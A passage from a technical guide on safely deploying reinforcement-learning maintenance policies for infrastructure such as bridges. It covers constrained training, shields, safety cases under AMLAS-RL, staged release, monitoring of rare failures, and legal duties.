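The result for the mixture is the most encouraging one for a real operator. None of the four thresholds was optimal, but together they covered the range in which the decision matters. An agency whose districts follow different rules may already have such records, if the districts maintain similar assets.

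With a single threshold of 5, the program could not learn when to replace the machine, because the data contained no case of waiting beyond that point. Following that threshold cost 7.92, or 56% more than the best policy. To supply the missing cases, Tran and colleagues calculated how wear might have continued on the replaced machines, using increases in wear observed elsewhere in the data, mostly on newer machines.

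This works in their example because the simulated machine wears at the same average rate however worn it already is. The X-ray tubes in the study by Verleijsdonk and colleagues may wear faster near the end of their lives. If so, adding increases in wear from newer tubes would underestimate the risk of waiting, and the learned policy would replace the tubes too late.

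## Limiting the policy's actions in training and in service

Operating records can only support or rule out a candidate policy. An operator can change what the policy does by restricting its actions during training, in service, or both. The table lists four ways to do this, from most lenient to strictest.

| Method | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Nothing about the failure probability | – |
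| Constraint on expected cost | Average damage within the limit once training has converged | Training converges, and the simulator is right |
| Shield that blocks actions | Failure probability within the limit for any policy | The transition probabilities, or their assumed ranges, are right |
| Planner with a hard constraint | No schedule that breaks the constraint | Forecasts are accurate, and a permitted schedule exists |

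The bearing study covered both ends of this list, with penalties that failed to protect the bearings and a planner that lost none.

### Training under a constraint

Someone has to guess how large a penalty for failure should be. Constrained training instead starts from a limit and adjusts the penalty until the policy meets that limit. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou use this method for risk. Their budget limits need no penalty, because the state includes the spending so far and the simulator, as in Gross's model, replaces work that would exceed the budget with doing nothing. As their formulas are written, exceeding the budget cancels the work on every component, so if the budget covers only nine of ten requested repairs, none are done.

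For risk, let $c_t$ be the total cost in year $t$, $g_t$ the part of it that comes from damage, and $\alpha$ the limit on expected damage. Training then solves

$$
\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\,(c_t + \lambda g_t)\right] - \lambda\alpha ,
$$

where $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is an extra price on damage. The program trains the policy at the current price and updates the price after each simulated lifetime, with a small step size $\eta$:

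$$
\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t g_t - \alpha\right)\right).
$$

The penalty weight on damage rises when damage exceeds the limit and falls when damage is below it. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou calculate $g_t$ as the expected damage given the estimated condition of the components, so it measures the policy's risk even over a lifetime without a failure.

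The three-state asset shows how the best policy can exceed a safety limit when the cost assigned to failure is too low. Suppose a repair costs 1, nothing is discounted, and the failure probability over three years must not exceed 1%. If a failure costs less than about 6.2, the best policy never repairs, and the asset fails with probability 5.4%. If it costs between 6.2 and 12.5, the policy repairs a worn asset in the second year but not in the third, and the failure probability is 2.16%. Only above 12.5 does the policy always repair and meet the limit, with a failure probability of 0.75%.

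No failure penalty produces a policy with a failure probability of exactly 1%. The update raises the penalty when the policy's failure probability is 2.16% and lowers it when it is 0.75%, so with an exact optimizer the penalty would hover around 12.5 and training would keep switching between the two policies. The failure probability would average 1% over the training run, with the riskier policy in place about 18% of the time. However, the operator receives only one network, which could be the riskier one, so an approver should compute the final network's failure probability instead of relying on the training average.

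### Ten components under a budget or a risk limit

Andriotis and Papakonstantinou tested the method on ten components that form four links between two points. The system fails when the two points are no longer connected. It runs for 50 yearly steps, and routine inspections identify a component's condition correctly 70% to 84% of the time. Each component has five combinations of repair and inspection, which makes about 9.8 million combinations for all ten. To avoid listing every combination, they gave each component its own small network with five outputs. All ten networks receive the same information, but not each other's choices.

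The first limit was a budget for each five-year period, set at nine levels from 5% to 30% of the cost of rebuilding the system. Replacing one component costs 10% of that amount. Raising the budget above 25% made practically no difference. Cutting it from 20% to 15% raised the risk considerably but saved little maintenance money over the 50 years. The policy also skipped most inspections to keep money for replacements, and at 15% it inspected mainly the component that the shortest connection most depended on.

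In other runs, Andriotis and Papakonstantinou limited the expected discounted damage to between 1 and 3.25 times the rebuilding cost. A system failure costs 50 times the rebuilding cost at once and 2.5 times for each year it lasts. Because later damage is discounted, a limit of 2.75 allows a failure probability of at most about 5% if all failures happen in the first year, but about 18% if they all happen in the last. The unconstrained policy already essentially met this limit. They call the results for limits below 2 practically unrealistic because the policy had to replace components so often.

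Without any limits, the best of several optimized rules cost about 42% more than the trained policy. This comparison does not show how a rule would perform against the policy under the same budget or risk limit. The rules also used the same repair thresholds for all components, although some decayed much faster than others.

Andriotis and Papakonstantinou added the budget to the state but considered it impractical to add a risk limit, because the state would need the whole distribution of accumulated costs. Recent shields instead add a single number, the failure probability that the policy may still incur. They can also enforce the limit during training, which the Lagrange multiplier cannot.

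### How a shield decides what to allow

A shield first computes the lowest attainable failure probability for each state, using the same backward calculation as a model checker. It then allows only actions that keep the total risk within the limit.

The asset has only three states, so this can be done by hand. The table is based on the assumption that the operator repairs a worn asset in all later years.

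| Years left | Good | Worn, repair now | Worn, wait now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.16% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 2.53% | 11.9% |

Suppose the limit is 3% over three years and the asset starts in the good state. The lowest attainable failure probability is 0.75%, so the policy can take some extra risk. The shield starts with a risk budget $y$ of 3% and divides it among the states that can follow. Each next state $s'$ gets a budget $v(s')$, which must be at least the lowest attainable failure probability there. The shield allows an action $a$ only if

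$$
\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \le y .
$$

After one year the asset is good with probability 0.8 and worn with probability 0.2. If the good state gets its minimum of 0.4%, the worn state can have

$$
\frac{3\% - 0.8 \times 0.4\%}{0.2} = 13.4\%.
$$

Waiting with a worn asset and two years left requires a failure budget of 11.8%. The available budget is 13.4%, so the shield allows it. The year of waiting uses up 10 points, and if the asset survives, its budget for the last year is (13.4% − 10%)/0.9, or 3.8%. Waiting again would require 10%, so the shield forces a repair. The total failure probability is 0.2 × 11.8% + 0.8 × 0.4%, or 2.68%.

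The shield could also assign the spare risk to the good state. It would then require a repair if the asset is worn after one year. If the asset becomes worn only in the second year, the shield would let the policy wait in the third, for a total risk of 2.03%.

A policy that waits only when the asset is good after the first year, or only when it is worn, stays within the limit, but a policy that waits in both cases fails with probability 3.96%. A shield cannot stop this third policy while allowing the two safe ones, because in each run the asset is either good or worn after the first year, and the shield cannot observe what the policy would have done in the other case.

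Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that this is a general problem. For any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with only five states in which no shield can keep every policy safe without interfering with some safe ones. Someone therefore has to choose how to divide the permitted risk. When there are several bridges, that choice also affects which bridge's users bear the risk, so the operator should make it openly, for example by setting a limit for each bridge.

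The conflict disappears when the limit is zero. A shield can then allow every action that leaves a certain way to avoid failure, and it never blocks a safe policy. In Gross's three-bridge model, where every failure is avoidable, such a shield would reduce the trained policy's 3.55% to zero without retraining.

Like the reward, a shield with a 20-year limit can allow neglect near the end of the 20 years, because the resulting failures would come too late to count. The operator can prevent this by also requiring that the bridges finish in good enough condition to meet the limit for the next period.

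### Why limiting each step is not enough

A simpler shield blocks any action that adds too much risk compared with the safest one, without counting risks taken earlier. In the example, waiting adds 9.6 percentage points of risk in the second year and 8 in the third. A threshold of 10 points would allow both waits, and the asset would fail with probability 5.4%. A threshold of 9 points would allow only the wait in the third year, which keeps the total probability of failure to 2.16%, within the limit. But an operator would have to calculate that total to know which threshold is safe.

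Heck and colleagues measured this effect in several simulated tasks. In a power-management task with a 1% limit on the probability of reaching a bad state, a policy optimized for reward alone reached one with probability 47.9%. A step-by-step shield allowed nearly all of the policy's actions and did not reduce that probability. Their shield, which accounts for total risk, reduced it to 1.0% and still allowed 79% of the actions. The strictest shield, which permits no avoidable risk, allowed 77%.

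Limits on the failure probability at each step can work if they add up to the total limit. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, let the main policy take an action only if taking it and then following a cautious backup policy keeps the failure probability below that step's threshold. Otherwise the backup policy acts. For an episode of $T$ steps, each threshold can be the total limit divided by $T$, but equal shares are very strict. With a 3% limit split into 1% for each of the three years, this shield would never let the policy wait with a worn asset, and the failure probability would be only 0.75%.

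Heck and colleagues' shield can also learn from experience which choices to allow, but it can safely add choices only between episodes. They prove that updating it during an episode can allow unsafe policies, even if every version of the shield is safe by itself. For bridges, an episode lasts decades, so the developers should build the shield from simulated runs and freeze it before the policy goes into service.

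### When the shield relies on a wrong simulator

These calculations assume known transition probabilities. If the developers take them from the training simulator, the shield repeats the simulator's errors. Suppose again that 4% of repairs really end in failure instead of 2%. The shield that allows waiting in the second year promises a failure probability of 2.68%, but the real one is

$$
0.2 \times (10\% + 0.9 \times 4\%) + 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 4\% = 3.36\%.
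$$

Checking the policy and the shield together in the same simulator would not reveal this.

A robust shield, like a robust MDP, assumes the worst values within each range. If a range extends to 4%, the shield would block waiting in the second year. It could still allow waiting in the third year after two good years, because the total is then at most 2.45%. If the limit were 1%, no robust shield would exist, because even constant repairs could leave a failure probability of 1.49%.

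*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build such shields from data. The method estimates a range for each transition probability so that all the ranges together contain the true values with a stated confidence, 95% in the experiments. With the same confidence, every shielded policy stays within the limit, both in training and in service. In two variants of each of three simulated tasks, policies with shields based on single best estimates often broke the limit when data were scarce. Policies with robust shields stayed within it but earned less reward, and a robust shield could not be built from too few samples.

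The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. Bridge owners have few records of neglected bridges in poor condition, where the shield most needs precise values. The ranges would be widest for these bridges, and the shield would trigger repairs early.

Data also cannot prove that an event is impossible, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the possible transitions are known or that every possible transition has at least a certain probability. A shield based on Gross's model would rely on the first assumption. Because that model treats sudden collapses as impossible, the shield would not protect against them.

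### What a learned shield can promise

When the transition probabilities are unknown, a network can learn to estimate the lowest attainable cost. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) adds a risk budget to the state and uses such a network to divide the budget. When the proposed actions exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the safest action by the network's estimate, with just enough probability to bring the expected cost back within the budget.

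The guarantee depends on the network's largest error $\Delta$. For a policy that starts with risk budget $x_0$,

$$
\text{expected cost} \le x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},
$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. If a failure costs 1 and $\gamma_c$ is 0.99, an error of 0.1 percentage points adds 20 points to the bound. A shield with a 1% budget would then guarantee only that the discounted failure probability is at most 21%. To keep the addition below 0.1 points, the network's error would have to be below 0.0005 points in every state. Without discounting, which a limit on the failure probability requires, the formula gives no bound at all.

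Actual results can be much better than the bound. On six simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each, PROSH exceeded its cost limits only occasionally and by small amounts. But these tasks allow an average cost of 5 or 10 per episode, so the network can learn from many costly events. A maintenance simulator produces far fewer. The proof that the shield can still reach the best permitted reward also covers only deterministic environments, whereas real assets decay randomly.

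### When no safe action is left

Maintenance is also difficult in a way the robot tasks are not, because the safest action is usually a repair, and the crew or money for it may be unavailable.

Suppose ten three-state assets start in good condition, each with its own shield, and share a crew that can repair one asset a year. After the first year, an average of two are worn. The shield on each worn asset correctly calls for a repair, but the crew can carry out only one. The expected number of failures in the second year is then 0.13, about three times the 0.04 expected if the crew could repair every worn asset.

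The remedy is to compute one shield for the whole system, with the crew and the budget included in the state. Spending the last of the budget then leads to a state with a higher attainable failure probability, so the shield blocks that spending while other actions are still available. This requires a model of all the assets together, which soon becomes too large for exact computation.

Including the budget in the state does not by itself prevent shortages. In one of Andriotis and Papakonstantinou's simulated lifetimes, a component failed in year 38 and stayed out of service until the next budget arrived in year 40. On average, the system's failure probability peaked just before each new budget cycle. Their policy balanced this risk against cost, whereas a shield that limited the failure probability would have forced it to keep a larger reserve.

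Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues prove that their shield never runs out of permitted actions as long as the real probabilities lie within its ranges. A strike, a price increase or a sudden drop in a rating can still put the operator in a state where no action meets the limit. PROSH then falls back on the action it estimates to be safest. This is a sensible default, but for a bridge it may mean doing nothing because the budget has run out. The operator needs an engineer who can order measures outside the policy's usual list, such as a weight restriction, closure or emergency funds. Adding closure to the model as an action also gives the shield a safe action to fall back on, if the cost of closure is realistic.

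### The cost of too much caution

A shield can also cause needless maintenance. It blocks waiting, but it blocks repairs only if the model includes their risks. If every simulated repair succeeds, the safest action is nearly always more maintenance. The component replacements under Andriotis and Papakonstantinou's tightest risk limits are an example of this extra work, and they also increased the cost of planned shutdowns.

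A shield that overrides a large share of the policy's decisions is a warning sign. In one of Heck and colleagues' tasks, a corridor with a pit, the strictest shield allowed only 2% of the choices made by a policy trained for reward alone. With such a shield, the operator is in effect running the fallback. The approver could evaluate the fallback alone and might find that the trained policy adds nothing.

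Frequent overrides also put the policy in situations that did not arise in training. Developers can avoid this by training with the shield on, as Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues did. If they add the shield later, the approver has to recompute the costs and failure probabilities for the policy and shield together.

### When a rule or a planner is the better choice

When there are only a few assets, an exact method can replace both the training and the shield. Goodall and Belardinelli note that linear programming can solve constrained MDPs that are small enough to list in full. The three-bridge model may be small enough for an even simpler method. Its state includes the year, so a single backward pass finds the best policy for a given failure penalty. Repeating this for ten or twenty penalties would show the operator what each reduction in failure probability costs.

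A planner with a hard constraint suits equipment whose remaining life is known fairly accurately, like the bearings. It is less suitable where failures are partly random. Even repairing the three-state asset can end in failure, so no schedule can rule failure out, and a planner required to prevent all failures would find no solution.

A fixed rule is preferable when it costs about the same as the trained policy, as it did for the 25-year-old sewer pipes, because engineers can audit it line by line. An operator can also keep a rule within a limit on the failure probability by computing that probability for several thresholds and choosing the cheapest threshold that meets the limit.

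The case for learning is strongest when many assets affect one another. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou's policies replaced components of the same link together, to avoid closing it twice, and when one component failed, they also repaired others in that link. Engineers could write rules for this, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and a planner would have to compare millions of them every year for many possible ways the assets could decay.

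A planner is seldom too slow for the yearly decision, because the owner has weeks to make it. Speed matters more when testing the planner in simulation. A test of 30,000 simulated lifetimes involves 600,000 decisions. At one minute per decision, a planner would need 417 days on one processor, or about four days on 100. A small trained network could make that many decisions within minutes, so its developers could repeat the test after every change to the model.

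## The safety case and a release in stages

Someone has to combine the results of all these checks into one decision. Regulated industries do this with a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument starts from one claim, for example that the probability of any bridge falling to 2 or lower within 20 years is at most 1%. It divides this claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence or a stated assumption.

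The safety case for the three-bridge policy in the study by Gross would fail for two reasons. The computed probability is 11.9%, and the claim that the model matches real bridges would rest on decay probabilities that are mostly invented.

### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The table gives the claim behind each stage in plain words.

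| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The policy has the right share of the system's safety requirements | Hazard analysis, descriptions of the system and its surroundings |
| 2. Requirements | The developers' version of the requirements keeps their meaning | Limits on whole sequences of decisions, with a note of any that conflict with the main goal |
| 3. Data management | The simulator and the test plans suit the real task | Data requirements with reasons, and plans for training, internal tests and verification |
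| 4. Learning | The policy meets the requirements in the developers' tests | Development log, including the reward, and test results |
| 5. Verification | The policy also meets them in independent tests | Random trials, trials in dangerous situations, model checking |
| 6. Deployment | The whole system is safe with the policy installed | Tests in operational scenarios, and a log of faulty behaviour |

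Stage 3 differs most from the original because a simulator produces the training data. The simulator has to reproduce real dynamics, cover the operating environment and supply the same inputs the policy will receive in service. The policy also has to encounter important states often enough during training. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers are not allowed to see it while they build the policy.

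Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the stages with a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

| | Reached goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests (1,000 trials) | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Random verification trials (500) | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
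| Trials starting near the obstacle (250) | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to Stage 3. It would have passed if it had been tested only in random trials. The equivalent test for a maintenance policy would start the simulation with two bridges in poor condition and no money in the budget.

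The other results are also weaker than they look. The second requirement limits every mission, but the test result is an average, and a vehicle that averages 15.5 steps can exceed 20 on many missions. With 1,000 trials, a success rate of 60.2% has a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 63%, so it does not establish that the true rate is at least 60%.

The printed formulas for the model checker also contain a mistake. State 2 stands for a collision and state 3 for reaching the goal, but the formulas swap them. Read literally, they require at least 60% of missions to end in a collision. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the mistake may exist only in the paper. Even so, an approver should read the definition of every label before trusting a computed probability.

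Imrie and colleagues assume that their simulator captures the vehicle and its environment perfectly. They leave to future work with a physical robot the question of how to produce evidence for a policy that trains in simulation and then runs on a real machine. They describe Stage 6 but could not carry it out because the vehicle had failed Stage 5. AMLAS-RL therefore gives a maintenance team a sound sequence of steps, but the team must make its own argument about the gap between simulation and the real asset.

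### What operators have deployed

Little evidence has been published from real infrastructure. Borsotti and colleagues' review of offshore wind maintenance covers 54 papers published up to 2025. They report that all the studies relied on simulated environments and that nobody had yet reported a trained policy running in a live wind farm. They also warn that companies often keep deployments confidential and that journals favour positive results, so unreported trials may exist, including failed ones. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports that most studies of connected physical systems, including railways, have not progressed beyond simulation either.

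Even policies meant only to advise people have mostly stayed in simulation. In *Quantifying Uncertainty of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Decision Making*, Spangler and Cole (2023) designed a tool to help nuclear operators schedule repairs and order spare parts. In simulations of a single component over 200 months, it cut maintenance spending by about half compared with optimized fixed schedules. They call these studies preliminary.

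The closest deployed example comes from cloud computing. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* describes Narya, a service that predicts which host machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud are about to fail and chooses how to respond, partly through reinforcement learning. Over 15 months, it reduced interruptions to customers' virtual machines by an average of 26% compared with the earlier fixed rules. In *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, Microsoft reports over 36% fewer reboots for a later system that builds on Narya.

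This shows that a learned policy can improve on fixed rules in service, but Narya keeps experimenting on live machines to learn which response works best. Unlike a bridge owner, a cloud provider can count thousands of interruptions and compare responses within months, so Narya's record is weak evidence of how a bridge policy would perform.

### From recorded advice to limited autonomy

Without a comparable deployment to learn from, an owner should release the policy gradually. The conditions below are suggestions, and the owner has to set numerical values for them before the release starts.

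| Stage | Start when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's advice goes on record, but nobody follows it | The frozen network meets the safety requirement in the model over the plausible range of decay rates | Inputs are missing or unfamiliar, assets decay faster than predicted, or the advice neglects an asset without a good reason |
| An engineer approves or rejects each recommendation | The record covers a full budget cycle, and the engineers have caught deliberately planted errors | A monitoring alarm goes off, reviewers miss planted errors, or an asset needs emergency work after a recommended wait |
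| The policy acts alone on a few assets | The owner can tolerate their failure, they have their own budget, and a shield and, where records allow, a formal promotion test support the step | Failures or shield interventions clearly exceed the prediction, or something happens that the model treats as impossible |

The owner cannot learn from the recording stage what would have happened if someone had followed the new policy's advice, because the incumbent policy still determines every decision and so affects the condition of the assets. The owner can check whether the model predicts decay under those decisions, whether the inputs arrive on time and where the two policies differ. For the three-bridge policy, one budget cycle lasts four years.

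Limited autonomy might suit pumps that have a spare, or small pipes under a field. These assets need a separate budget, because otherwise the policy could take money from assets it does not control. Gross's policy picks one combination of actions for all three bridges, so an owner could not put it in charge of a single bridge without retraining it. Good results on pumps would also be little evidence of how well a policy would work on bridges, which decay differently and whose failures have worse consequences.

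Stopping the policy does not undo its decisions. If it has postponed 30 repairs that the old rule would have scheduled, and the crews can fit in ten extra repairs a year, clearing the backlog takes three years. The owner should cap the number of postponed repairs and reserve money for them. The old rule also has to remain usable, with staff who know how to apply it.

### What to monitor when failures are rare

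Suppose a policy controls 500 assets, each with a claimed yearly failure probability of 1 in 2,000. The owner should expect one failure in four years, or two if the real risk is twice as high. The chance of seeing no failure in that time is 37% in the first case and 14% in the second, so four years without a failure is only weak evidence that the risk is as low as claimed.

Deterioration gives an earlier warning because it happens much more often. Say the model assumes that a bridge in fair condition has a 5% chance of dropping a level each year, and the real figure is 10%. The owner wants an alarm with at most about a 5% chance of going off when the model is right and a 90% chance of going off when the rate has doubled. With $p_0$ as the assumed rate and $p_1$ as the doubled one, the number of yearly inspections needed is approximately

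$$
n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.282\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.359 + 0.384}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 220.
$$

The model predicts 11 drops in 220 inspections, and the doubled rate would produce 22. An alarm set at 17 or more drops meets both conditions almost exactly. An owner with 100 such bridges would complete that many inspections early in the third year, but the three-bridge network would need 73 years.

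Rarer events take more observations to detect a change in their rate. Detecting a doubling from an assumed rate of 0.5% takes about 2,400 inspections. Using failures alone, detecting a doubling from 1 failure per 2,000 assets a year takes about 24,000 asset-years.

Real assets differ in age and condition, so the owner should add up the model's predicted probability of a drop for each inspected asset and compare the total with the observed number of drops. The prediction has to allow for inspection error. If inspectors record a drop for 5% of the bridges that have not changed, they will record drops at almost 10% of inspections even when the model's 5% decay rate is correct, and the rate will appear to have doubled. A shared cause such as a wet year can also trigger the alarm, because the formula treats the bridges as independent. Checking after every inspection also adds false alarms, unless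 the owner uses a method designed for repeated checks, such as the betting test.

If a policy also decides when to inspect, its mistakes can go unnoticed, because inspectors record deterioration only on the assets they inspect. The owner should therefore inspect a random sample of assets every year, whatever the policy recommends.

Unfamiliar inputs are easy to monitor in a small model. If the real bridges reach a combination of ratings, budget and year outside the 27,856 states that COOL-MC built for Gross's policy, the model did not predict it. The check should also cover changes between states, because when a bridge's rating falls from 6 to 4 in one year, the resulting state may be among the 27,856 even though the model rules out that drop. In a large network, where nobody can list every state, developers can record how often training visited states similar to the current one.

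The number of times a policy disagrees with engineers can be misleading. Verleijsdonk and colleagues compared the wear levels at which a trained policy and a near-optimal rule would replace an X-ray tube. Only 13% of the decisions were identical, although the two performed about equally well. In 65% of cases, the levels differed by no more than 2% of the wear at which a tube fails. It is more useful to track how much each disagreement changes the computed failure probability, and whether the policy tends to wait where engineers would repair.

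The owner can treat shield interventions the same way. If the shield overrode 2% of decisions in simulation and overrides 6% in service, the assets are probably in worse condition than the model predicted, or the policy is operating in situations that training rarely covered.

### What an engineer's approval adds

An engineer's approval does not guarantee that the second stage is safe, because reviewers may accept a recommendation just because the system made it. Hawkins and colleagues mention this tendency, known as automation bias, and advise accounting for it when deciding how much of a safety requirement the machine must meet and how much people can cover.

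Postponing repairs makes the problem worse because a bad approval usually has no visible consequence. An engineer who wrongly approves a year's wait for the worn asset in the three-state example will see nothing go wrong nine times out of ten, and may trust the next recommendation more. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the first bearing under the DQN policy ran for 515 steps before it failed, so a reviewer would already have approved hundreds of decisions that looked harmless. People can make the same mistake without any software, as the neglect of the Fern Hollow Bridge showed.

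Engineers can write down their own decision before they see the policy's. The approval form can show how many times the policy has already postponed the repair, and the computed failure probability if they repair now and if they wait. The form can also require a written reason for waiting, and after a set number of waits, someone more senior has to decide.

The owner can test the review by planting wrong recommendations for reviewers to catch. If they catch all 20, the 95% upper bound on the share they miss is still 14%. The safety case should use that figure instead of assuming that an engineer would notice an error. Most of the planted errors should be recommendations to wait without good reason, since those are the hardest to spot.

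### Legal duties

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A policy that decides when to repair water mains could qualify if its errors would directly endanger people or the network. It is less clear whether a bridge-repair planner counts as part of managing road traffic, so the owner should get a legal opinion. Amendments can change the classification and the date the duties take effect, so the owner should check both in the consolidated text in force at the time of approval.

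Operators must assign trained people with the authority to oversee high-risk systems, and the Act requires a design that lets these people stay aware of automation bias. Operators must also keep these systems' automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months is far too short for maintenance, because the harm from a postponed repair may appear years later. Operators should keep the logs for at least as long as the planning horizon.

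Sector rules also apply. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's maintenance rule requires plant operators to monitor the equipment it covers against set goals, and to assess and manage the risk that maintenance adds before they carry it out. Operators who follow a trained policy still have both duties, including for work the policy recommends.
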